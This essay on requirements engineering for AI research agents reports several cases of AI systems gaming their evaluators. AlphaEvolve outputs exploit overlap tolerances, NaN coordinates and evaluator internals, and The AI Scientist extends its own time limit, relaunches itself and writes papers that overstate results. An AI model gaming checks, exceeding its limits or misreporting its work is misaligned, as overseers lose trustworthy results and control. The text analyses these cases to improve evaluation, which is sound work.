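If asked, everyone on the team would have agreed that the graphs had to exist and that the guards had to stay in character, but they hadn't thought to write this into the evaluator. Requirements engineers know this situation well. The textbook chapter *Risk reduction through prototyping* opens with a purchasing employee who cannot describe the software she needs but will know it when she sees it. Barry Boehm's *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (2000) shortens "I'll know it when I see it" to IKIWISI, and contrasts such requirements with the earlier practice of settling requirements before starting design.

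The usual remedy is a prototype, and each flawed output from AlphaEvolve served as one. As an algorithm, the method goes roughly like this:

1. Run the search with the current evaluator.
2. Inspect the best-scoring outputs, starting with any that beat a proven limit or improve very suddenly.
3. If an output is unacceptable, write down the requirement it violates in one sentence.
4. Add a check for that requirement, or change the output format so that no output can violate it. Confirm that the new evaluator rejects the bad output and still accepts known good ones.
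5. Remove the bad output and its descendants, and run the search again. Stop when inspection turns up nothing new.

The third step can fail in a useful way. In a problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, the team believed they knew exactly which values of two constants made a certain inequality true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that broke the inequality for all other values. It succeeded for all but a small region of those values. When the team looked at the polynomials it had found, they realised that their analysis had not fully used the condition that the roots add up to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. They would have missed this if they had assumed that any surprising score meant a fault in the evaluator or the search. Tao has since said that such tools let mathematicians quickly test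 possible inequalities for counterexamples (quoted in Google DeepMind, 2026).

People can also learn from an output that they want something they never asked for. Quanta Magazine describes five mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve to look for large values of a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a set of items. They noticed that the program it produced became much shorter when the number of items was a power of two. When they worked out why, they found high-dimensional cubes that nobody had expected. The evaluator gave no credit for cubes, but the mathematicians found them because they read the program as well as the score.

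### Four circles in a square

Suppose a researcher wants to fit four equal circles, as large as possible, into a square with sides of length 1. The best radius is 0.25, so the four radii add up to 1. The evaluator returns the sum of the radii and rejects any circle that crosses the square's edge. Because computers round numbers, circles that only touch can appear to overlap slightly, so the researcher lets any two circles overlap by up to 0.01.

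In the first run, the agent returns circles of radius 0.2525. The centres of neighbouring circles are 0.495 apart and their radii add up to 0.505, so they overlap by exactly 0.01. The score is 1.01. The researcher knows that a score above 1 is impossible, looks at the picture, writes down "circles must not overlap at all" and sets the tolerance to zero.

In the second run, the agent returns circles of radius 10 and gives their centres as NaN, the value computers use for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. The evaluator rejects a pair if the sum of the radii is greater than the distance between the centres. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the evaluator rejects nothing and the score is 40. The researcher writes down "every coordinate must be an ordinary number" and adds a check. In the third run, the agent returns circles of radius 0.25, or slightly less to allow for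 rounding.

The researcher could have repaired the first output instead of the evaluator. Shrinking the circles to radius 0.2475 without moving them removes the overlap and gives a valid packing whose radii sum to 0.99. This is slightly below the best possible sum because the agent had placed the centres for larger circles.

The same issue arises in a real benchmark, where the task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that systems have used different tolerances. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allowed no overlap, while the one in OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, allowed overlaps of up to a millionth. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used OpenEvolve's checker for its main run, then repeated the search with AlphaEvolve's exact one. In *EvoDuet* (2026), the winning program itself shrinks the radii until no circle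 touches another or a wall.

| Result | Overlap allowed | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | None | 2.635863 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | Yes | 2.6359833 |
| ShinkaEvolve, exact check | None | 2.6359777 |
| EvoDuet | None | 2.6359831 |

Shrinking all 26 radii by a millionth would remove any overlap that a tolerance of a millionth permits and lower their sum by 0.000026. ShinkaEvolve's main run beat AlphaEvolve by 0.00012, so the tolerance can't explain that lead. But the run beat EvoDuet by only 0.0000002, which the tolerance could easily explain, and ShinkaEvolve's exact result is lower than EvoDuet's. The requirement that circles must not overlap even by a millionth comes from wanting a mathematical record, and wouldn't matter to someone cutting discs out of sheet metal.

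An exact check is not always practical. For a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one, Georgiev and colleagues accepted configurations with a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, because it can be proved that a perfect configuration then exists nearby. The researcher with the four circles had no such reason for their tolerance.

### The AI Scientist

Agents that run whole research projects can violate an unstated requirement in more ways. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, which proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* reported that when experiments in one run hit a time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. The blog post *danger ai scientist danger* quotes Sakana's paper on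 two other runs. In one, the code kept relaunching itself until somebody intervened, and in the other it saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes a mundane explanation of the first incident from Jimmy Koppel, who had studied the system in detail. The AI Scientist's coding tool shows a language model an error message and asks for a fix, and if the error is that time ran out, a longer limit is a fix. Koppel is probably right, although some people took the incident to mean that the system had gone rogue. The limit was there to cap computing time, but nothing in the prompts that Sakana released indicated that the model should leave it alone. Sakana's researchers recognised the problem once they saw it, and the obvious repair is to enforce the limit from a separate process that the agent can't edit.

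A less obvious failure occurred when The AI Scientist tried to make neural network training more energy-efficient by reducing computation without losing accuracy. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), citing an independent evaluation, reports that the new method raised accuracy but also used more computation. The system's paper still presented this as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. In another project, the plan was to run cross-validation (repeated testing on different portions of the data) with several settings. After later edits, the code tested only one setting, but the write-up still described them all.

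The AI Scientist has a reviewer module, but Rasheed and colleagues explain that it checks whether a paper is consistent with itself, not whether the reported measurements test the original aim. A person who reads only the finished paper can easily make the same mistake. To catch it, somebody has to reread the request, which calls for lower cost, and compare the cost before and after. A few lines of code could automate this check, provided the system still has the original aim when it writes the paper.

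### Automating the inspection

Newer models still exploit evaluators. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-scheduling task in which a program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the running software for the evaluator's functions and used them to try out solutions. The researchers found this by reading the programs. Genuine solutions reached scores of about 0.01 and the exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This rule was quick to apply, but it would also discard a real breakthrough and would miss any exploit with a modest score. The researchers were guessing which scores are plausible instead of naming the requirement, which is the third step of the loop.

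Reading programs by hand is slow, so several teams have given part of the job to language models. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a model being trained to do machine-learning engineering had learned to shuffle the sample answer file and submit it. The researchers had a second model examine each program before it ran and give suspected exploits a negative reward. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate agent inspect every candidate that passes the evaluator, and bars the ones it flags from becoming parents, because one exploit with an inflated score can come to dominate an evolutionary search.

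AlphaEvolve now has a critique agent that looks for common loopholes while users set up an experiment. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, found the agent effective at spotting these before the search began, but new exploits still often appeared later. In one user's experiment, the program created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

A model that inspects other models' work can also be exploited. In training experiments described in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with complicated code that overwhelmed the model judging them, which then passed wrong answers. An extra check on style stopped this. *Gaia2* also tests the evaluator separately by altering correct solutions in ways known to keep them right or make them wrong, then checking whether the evaluator can tell which are which. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier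 Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates most of the testing and repair. It uses the exploits that agents find to guide repairs, checks that honest solutions still pass, and then tries the repaired evaluator against stronger agents that took no part in the repairs. These methods should reduce the inspector's workload considerably, but someone still has to decide what counts as an honest solution.

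### Faults that nobody notices

The team caught the error in the triangle problem because Razborov had already proved what the best score was. Open problems have no proven best score to check against. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of numbers that have both few different sums and few different products, and found some that did slightly better than the standard construction. The sets were valid, and a less expert team might have announced a discovery. But after analysing them, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage was an artefact of the sets' small size and would vanish for very large ones, which were what they cared about.

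A fault can also go unnoticed if the evaluator never tests for it. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team asked for a method that worked on a grid of any size but scored it only on perfect-square sizes. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for every perfect square, but the team saw that its results on other sizes were inconsistent only when they ran a program on all sizes.

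Each fix to an evaluator may also leave another gap. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide what a language model should drop from its working memory to save space. Two early runs scored the same as a model that drops nothing, because the evolved programs had skipped the step that limits how much to keep. In a later, much longer run, another program got a false score by rewriting code that was supposed to be off limits. Both exploits were possible because the evaluator was not set up to enforce every rule about the output. After the first exploit, it might have been better to list all of these rules and enforce them.

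Repeatedly repairing an evaluator can also use up the tasks available to test it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search that used an exploit to reach a perfect score on 30 secure-coding tasks, where the original version had scored 46.7 out of 100. In other runs, programs had memorised how the test cases crashed. The researchers therefore judge security on separate tasks that the search never sees. But once someone uses a failure on those tasks to improve the evaluator, the tasks are no longer a fair test, and the next round needs new ones.

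AlphaEvolve can go through thousands of wrong answers, but the catalyst agent's policy allows it only 40 syntheses. If the first 15 go to materials that look good only because the evaluator doesn't measure how long a catalyst lasts, the agent has used more than a third of its syntheses to learn one requirement. Trying the loop in a simulation first would save syntheses, though it can't reveal a requirement that depends on something the simulation leaves out, such as the sulphur in the feed. Some experiments can be tried only once, because they use up a rare sample or expose a patient to a drug. For those, a laboratory could rehearse on its own past projects by giving the agent the records up to some date, asking what it would do next, and having the people who were there say what is wrong with the answer.

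## The Navier–Stokes problem and what mathematicians wanted besides a proof

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. A computer checked the proof, and the theorem is one that the institute's official description asks for. Yet three days after the announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists declared that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians were "severely misaligned" (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The mathematicians wanted several things that the problem statement didn't mention, although they had been saying so in public for years.

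### The four statements

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up friction, pressure differences and the outside force. The second equation means the fluid is incompressible.

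Suppose the flow starts smooth, with no jumps or kinks in the velocity or any of its rates of change. The problem is whether it always stays smooth, or whether the speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing fluids at a blow-up.

The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official description, which the institute now publishes with corrections as *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022). It accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

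| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Any smooth force that fades away | For some start and some force, no smooth flow exists for all time |
| D | A repeating pattern | Any smooth, repeating force that fades with time | The same |

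Even this careful description needed a correction, because for the repeating case it did not require the pressure to repeat too. Without that condition, the pressure could keep falling forever in one direction, and a fluid at rest would start to accelerate with no outside force.

Proving C would not necessarily disprove A, because A assumes no force, whereas C lets the solver choose one. A blow-up without a force would disprove A and also prove C, since zero counts as a smooth force. A blow-up with a nonzero force would prove C but leave A open, so in principle both could be true. Fefferman explained that offering four statements was meant to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

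### How OpenAI set the task

OpenAI gave its own account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They had a new internal model that did unusually well on mathematics, so they set it to work on all the prize problems that were still open. The model ran as groups of agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

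For Navier–Stokes, the researchers suggested statements A and B to some groups, and C and D to others. When computing power is plentiful, this is a sensible way to handle a question with several readings, because nobody has to choose one beforehand. But all the readings came from one document, and none of the four statements requires a blow-up without a force.

The agents also received some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a blow-up in the Euler equations, without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

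A group of about 10,000 agents proved C and D on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

### Why the force mattered

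Anyone can produce a blow-up by choosing an outside force that is itself infinite. A much simpler equation illustrates this:

du/dt = u² + f

For any u that becomes infinite at time 1, one can work out the required f. For u = 1/(1 − t)², the force must be 2/(1 − t)³ − 1/(1 − t)⁴, which also becomes infinite at time 1. For u = 1/(1 − t), both du/dt and u² equal 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and no force is needed. The prize problem requires this kind of cancellation in the full equations. The acceleration, pressure and friction may all grow without bound, but what is left for the force must stay smooth.

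Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working on a way to make a fluid's velocity blow up with the help of an external force. Tao (2026) explains the idea in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a blog post from the night before OpenAI's announcement. The construction starts with a harmless flow and adds a layer of fine ripples that almost satisfies the equations by itself, then a layer of finer ripples, and so on without end. The velocity grows with each layer, and the force makes up for the small errors where the layers don't quite satisfy the equations. If the error in some layer has height h and k ripples per metre, its slope is of order hk, its curvature hk², and so on, so for the total force to be smooth the heights must shrink faster than any power of k grows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's own forces were mostly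 too rough.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, overcame this obstacle for the Euler equations in August 2026, with much help from AI models. OpenAI's agents overcame it for Navier–Stokes.

According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts had been leaving the force out of the problem because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blow-up occurs. The magazine expected some of them to call the new proof a loophole. That complaint would make sense, because the fluid in OpenAI's solution begins at rest and would never move without the force. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a fluid with no force applied to it ever blows up.

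Fefferman made a similar point about earlier results in which the fluid touched a wall. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, he said that without a boundary "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Presumably many mathematicians felt the same about a force, even a smooth one. Still, this case differs from the Erdős problems that were solved as written but not as meant, because the problem's author had deliberately allowed the force and was "thrilled" with the solution.

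The unforced question was soon settled. On 20 November Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI and with a version in Lean. They used a different method from OpenAI's, which specialists had thought might work. In this method, a computer finds a flow that very nearly repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

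The Navier–Stokes equations allow such a repetition if each copy is, say, half the size of the last, moves twice as fast and lasts a quarter as long. If the original pattern takes one second, the infinite series takes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 seconds. By then the speed has doubled infinitely many times. This result answers no to the question most people had in mind, and it proves more than the official problem statement required.

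### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their forced Euler result about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, together with a statement by Buckmaster. Scientific American and Quanta Magazine reported on it. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI heard of their progress and then concentrated on forcing, a route almost nobody else was taking. Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into OpenAI's Codex, and said the company would not say whether it had trained its model on user data.

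OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the project, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. In its announcement, it said anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, though this was not impossible. It said the proofs differed significantly and that the pair had priority on forced Euler. It also said that, after finishing its own proof, it had offered them a joint announcement recognising their priority.

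These accounts don't give outsiders enough to settle the question about the data. The origin of the underlying strategy is less disputed. Quanta Magazine reports that both groups relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites them.

### What the written problem left out

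None of Fefferman's four statements requires a proof that people can follow. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof of the Euler result "the most horrendous" he had ever read, although it was correct. He and Alpöge had planned to spend longer rewriting it but published early because of the competition, and he apologised that one of the papers could only count as "AI slop". In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, describes current models as much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions to people, and says their proofs tend to be cryptic, badly motivated and full of unnecessary complications.

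In his November post, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. All three came with a proof in Lean that a computer can check, but they differ in how easily a human can read them. The unforced Euler proof, which Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with Matei Coiculescu, is readable by humans. The Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable and its strategy is clear, but somebody still has to write it up properly. The last is Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central statement about prime numbers. An internal AI model produced this proof, which is enormous and exists only in Lean, so specialists have had to start by working out its strategy.

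Most mathematicians want to read a proof to understand why the theorem is true. William Thurston made the classic case for this in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), where he wanted to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics rather than how they prove theorems. A Hacker News comment on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* quotes a later, blunter statement by Thurston that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

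Thurston's essay tells a story that bears directly on Navier–Stokes. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years most other mathematicians had left the subject, and students heard that they should avoid it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought there were still interesting questions to answer. He had assumed his colleagues wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand things for themselves and earn credit for their own theorems. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the ideas and giving others the tools to continue.

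On 3 September 2026, while OpenAI's agents were still running, Tao warned that the same might happen to Navier–Stokes on a larger scale. He said the answer has little practical use, since engineers and weather forecasters already know what their simulations can and cannot do. He valued the problem mainly because work on it might lead to new ideas, and he feared that an AI-generated solution would contaminate it "as a source of further advances". eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) summarises a later part of the thread, in which he imagined a company running the entire search internally and keeping the process secret. The problem would then be technically solved, but mathematics would gain almost nothing. OpenAI published more than the company in his scenario, including the proof and an outline of how the agents worked.

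Mathematicians had already written most of these wishes down. On 2 June a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. According to the declaration:

- a proof should give understanding as well as certainty
- results should have authors who take credit and responsibility for them
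- nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument
- mathematicians should judge results by shared standards of depth and significance
- they should also choose their own research questions, and develop judgement by doing so

The declaration argues that AI threatens each of these, and that students and people early in their careers often have the most to lose. It also objects to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts on a commercial timetable.

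OpenAI's proof meets the third condition in one sense, since anyone can read it and run the Lean check. But nobody outside the company can use the model that found it. The European Mathematical Society called this a major problem in an otherwise admiring statement. On the day of the announcement, Tao also complained that AI companies don't publish their failures, so a researcher choosing a problem can't tell which ones their models still can't solve.

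### Softgoals and the links between them

None of these wishes has a sharp test. Software engineers have a method for such cases, the Non-Functional Requirements Framework, which Lawrence Chung, John Mylopoulos and colleagues set out most fully in *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering* (2000). It treats each quality as a softgoal and asks whether a design satisfices it, a word the economist Herbert Simon used for choosing something good enough rather than the best possible. The analyst draws a graph in roughly six steps:

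1. Write down each softgoal as a quality and the thing it applies to, such as "confidentiality of account records". Mark those that matter most.
2. Break each softgoal into smaller ones. Sometimes all the parts are needed, and sometimes any one will do.
3. When the parts are concrete enough, list things somebody could actually do about them, such as encrypting the records.
4. Draw a link from each possible action to every softgoal it affects, including those it was not meant for. A link can make the softgoal succeed, help it, hurt it or break it. Encryption helps confidentiality and hurts speed.
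5. Write down the reason for any link or priority that somebody might dispute.
6. Choose a set of actions and follow the links upwards. A helping link from a chosen action counts as partial evidence that the softgoal is satisficed, and a hurting link as partial evidence that it is not. Where the evidence conflicts, a person decides.

The links have no numbers, so the method doesn't produce a score, and two analysts may draw the links differently. The method is useful mainly because its fourth step makes people look for side effects before they commit.

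### A graph for "solve Navier–Stokes"

The hard goal at the top of the graph is a proof of A, B, C or D. OpenAI also had a softgoal, which was to tell the world how fast AI was progressing. The mathematicians would add softgoals of understanding, credit for earlier work, openness, and room for young researchers.

Some of these are easy to break into parts. Openness covers the proof, the process that led to it and access to the tools. Credit includes citing the papers that supplied the strategy and agreeing on who announces what. Understanding requires at least an argument that specialists can read, so the graph can include readability as one part of understanding for now.

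The things OpenAI could have done come below the softgoals. In the table, a question mark means the effect could go either way, and a dash means there is little or no effect.

| Possible action | Prompt news of AI progress | Readable argument | Credit for earlier work | Openness | Room for young researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put thousands of agents on a famous problem | Helps | ? | ? | – | Hurts |
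| Announce the result within days | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | ? | ? |
| Have specialists rewrite the proof before the announcement | Hurts | Helps | Helps | – | ? |
| Ask people already working on the problem before starting | Hurts | Helps | Helps | – | Helps |
| Publish the prompts and the failed attempts | – | – | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Every action that brings the news forward hurts something the mathematicians wanted, and most actions that help them also delay the news. The Fields medallists make the same connection in their declaration, where they complain that rushed announcements leave no time to write a proof up properly, isolate its new methods or cite the work it depends on. The table shows no conflict for publishing the prompts and failures, but only because it has no column for OpenAI's commercial interest in keeping its methods from competitors.

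The sixth step can be applied to readability. OpenAI announced its result three days after finding the proof, which hurts readability, but it also released a written version alongside the Lean code, which helps. Because the evidence conflicts, someone who knows the field has to judge. Two weeks later, the mathematicians in Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they were learning little from the solution. That suggests neither readability nor understanding was yet satisficed, although two weeks is a short time to absorb such a proof.

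The graph also shows a conflict between two of the mathematicians' wishes. They want people to share promising ideas openly, and they want students to have time to develop them. Tao observed that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has made much progress. Sharing unfinished work therefore hurts the people doing it, and he worried that researchers would stop sharing their best directions. This can happen without either side acting badly, and better behaviour by one company would not prevent it.

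OpenAI could have drawn most of this graph on 1 September, without hindsight. The Leiden Declaration had been public for three months and Thurston's essay for 32 years, and an agent asked to list what mathematicians want from a solution would very likely have found both. It would probably have missed the problem with rumours, which became clear only that week.

If OpenAI had drawn the graph and seen the conflict between speed and care, it might still have chosen speed, because a rival was apparently close to the same result. But the choice would have been deliberate. Some improvements would also have taken little effort. OpenAI could have instructed the agents to open with the main idea, say where the argument departs from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's, and explain why each long calculation is there.

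The agents could not have met other softgoals, however good their instructions, because only people at OpenAI could decide when to publish, whom to telephone first and whether to release the failures. Whoever draws the graph should therefore note which person or machine has to carry out each action.

### Whether an answer is enough

One can reasonably think that this is too much to expect of a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute published a question in 2000, its author deliberately allowed a force, and OpenAI's agents answered it. Under the institute's prize rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), a resolution in either direction is eligible, and a solution is judged by whether it answers the official description and whether mathematicians accept it. It doesn't have to be enlightening. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize. The European Mathematical Society called the solution a milestone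 in the history of mathematics and joined in celebrating it, but also raised questions about credit and access.

Understanding the proof can also wait, because a correct proof stays correct, and specialists can simplify it later or have a better model do it. Tao's fear that a machine-made solution would spoil the problem has not obviously come true so far. Within eleven weeks the harder, unforced question also had an answer, reached by a more familiar route. This doesn't show that the field is healthy, because the new result came out of the same race between people with access to the strongest models. It is also little evidence of whether a doctoral student can still find something to work on in fluid mechanics.

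Cohn gives the best argument against settling for answers, which is that people who lack understanding usually don't know what to ask, so the answer they request is often not the one that would help them most. He also thinks an impenetrable solution is barely progress, and cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which has had little impact because the wider community has not been able to follow it. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since Lean has removed the kind of doubt about correctness that remains about Mochizuki's work, but it still applies to whether people can understand the ideas. If they can't follow a proof, they can cite the theorem but don't learn a new method from it.

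For Navier–Stokes in particular, knowing the answer is not worth much by itself, as Tao explained before the problem was solved. If the goal was to settle the official question or demonstrate what the model could do, the project succeeded completely. But OpenAI says a major goal of its work is to help scientists advance research, and by that standard the qualities the proof lacks matter.

### Understanding has no agreed parts

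The framework works well for qualities that people know how to break into parts. Engineers agree fairly well on what makes a system secure, so they can list the parts of security and look up standard ways to achieve each one. Nobody has a comparable list for understanding. Readability is only part of it, since a reader can check every line of a proof without seeing why it works.

Thurston's essay illustrates the difficulty by listing seven ways of thinking about the derivative, the basic concept of calculus, including the slope of a tangent line, an instantaneous speed and a rule for manipulating symbols. Each is a real form of understanding, but a student who has only one may be unable to solve a problem that needs another, and no fixed selection from the list would suit every reader.

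In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes widely watched videos about mathematics, proposes that mathematicians define a "motivated explanation" more firmly and give people credit for a good one, much as they do for solving an open problem. This would correct a fault in the incentives, because, as Cohn notes, mathematicians currently give less credit for following up or polishing a discovery than for making it. The Fields medallists use a more distant marker of success, a textbook account that a graduate student, or even an undergraduate, can learn from.

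Either could go into the graph as a part of understanding. But both describe a text, and Cohn argues that a text cannot convey deep understanding, which people acquire by questioning an idea and rebuilding it for themselves. If he is right, an agent can help by writing clearly and answering questions, but no action it takes can satisfice this softgoal.

Agents could also game a proxy for understanding, as AlphaEvolve gamed its evaluators. If a judge model scored proofs on how well motivated they seemed, agents would learn to write introductions that sound illuminating. A test on people might be harder to game. A few graduate students could study the proof for a month and then try to apply its main idea to a related equation that the proof doesn't cover. This test would be slow and expensive, its results would depend heavily on the students, and it wouldn't show whether the idea was worth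 learning.

The framework also doesn't determine whose softgoals belong in the graph. In this case, the mathematicians broadly agreed and had drafted a joint statement. When stakeholders in a research goal want incompatible things, drawing the links is only preparation for a negotiation.

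## The Genesis Mission and goals on which stakeholders disagree

A national research programme has many more stakeholders than a mathematical problem, and some of their goals are incompatible. The Genesis Mission, in which the US Department of Energy applies AI to problems from fusion power to nuclear weapons, is a current example.

### The order, the aim and the list

President Trump began the mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs the Secretary of Energy to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order lists several purposes, including faster discovery, national security, "energy dominance" and a better return on taxpayers' money. It doesn't rank them or set targets for them, and it doesn't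 mention safety.

The mission's best-known aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science. It comes from a Department of Energy press release issued the same day, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). This aim is even vaguer than "find a cheaper catalyst". Productivity could mean papers, patents or working products, per dollar or per researcher, and doubling the number of papers might leave their impact unchanged.

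The order also required a list of at least 20 challenges. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26, including quantum algorithms, critical minerals and nuclear waste clean-up. Most have no numerical target. An exception is the electricity grid, where the department wants decisions made 20 to 100 times faster and cost and reliability improved by at least 10%. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the department should offer quantifiable outcomes and that Congress should insist on clear goals.

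The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* calls these priorities "stress tests" for the platform, which gives them a second purpose. A project could therefore succeed as a test of the platform without producing anything that people outside the department wanted.

By late 2026 the mission was large, but its funding was not settled. All 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories take part, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, counts about 15 federal agencies with commitments of more than $5 billion, a consortium of about 70 organisations, and industry commitments of $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models. The first year produced 297 projects, according to the department's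 *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the department's current name for AI.

People already disagree about what the mission should displace. Kovac (2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*) reports that the $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The mission's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offers about $468 million for Genesis work, but as of 23 November Congress had not passed a budget for it.

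### Goal trees and the London Ambulance Service

KAOS, a method that van Lamsweerde and colleagues began developing around 1990, describes a system as a tree of goals. The analyst starts with any goal, finds the goals above it by asking why people want it, and finds the goals below it by asking how they could achieve it. A goal's subgoals are complete if, together with the domain assumptions, they entail that goal, much as S and D must entail R. The analyst keeps splitting goals until each remaining one can be achieved by a single agent, which may be a person, a machine or a program. Goals assigned to software go into the specification, while goals assigned to people become assumptions that those people will do their part.

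The analyst then tries to break the tree with obstacle analysis. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if

O, D ⊢ not G

and D does not rule O out. In words, O could happen, and if it does, G fails.

In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier tried this on a well-documented disaster. On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched fully from paper to dispatch software. The software tracked ambulances by radio, relied on crews to report their status by pressing buttons, and looked for the nearest free vehicle. Its records soon stopped matching what was happening on the streets. It sent two ambulances to some incidents and distant ones to others. People still waiting rang again, and the extra calls and error messages slowed everyone down. The service went back to a partly manual system on 27 October, and to paper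 when the software froze on 4 November.

According to the official inquiry, the computer mostly did what its designers intended on the first two days and did not fail technically. The failure was in validation, because the design assumed nearly perfect information about where the ambulances were and what they were doing.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier started from the goal that an ambulance reaches the scene of an urgent incident within 14 minutes. They split this into two subgoals, which were to mobilise a close enough ambulance within three minutes and to have it arrive within another eleven. They negated these subgoals and found several obstacles. The ambulance might break down, get stuck in traffic or go to the wrong address. It might also never have been close enough, because the software had its position wrong.

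The last of these satisfies the definition. Suppose the software's record shows an ambulance round the corner when it is ten miles away, and the software sends it. The goal fails, given the domain assumption that nobody can drive ten miles across London in eleven minutes. If we ask how the record could be wrong, we find radio blackspots and crews who press the wrong button or forget to press one, all of which occurred in 1992.

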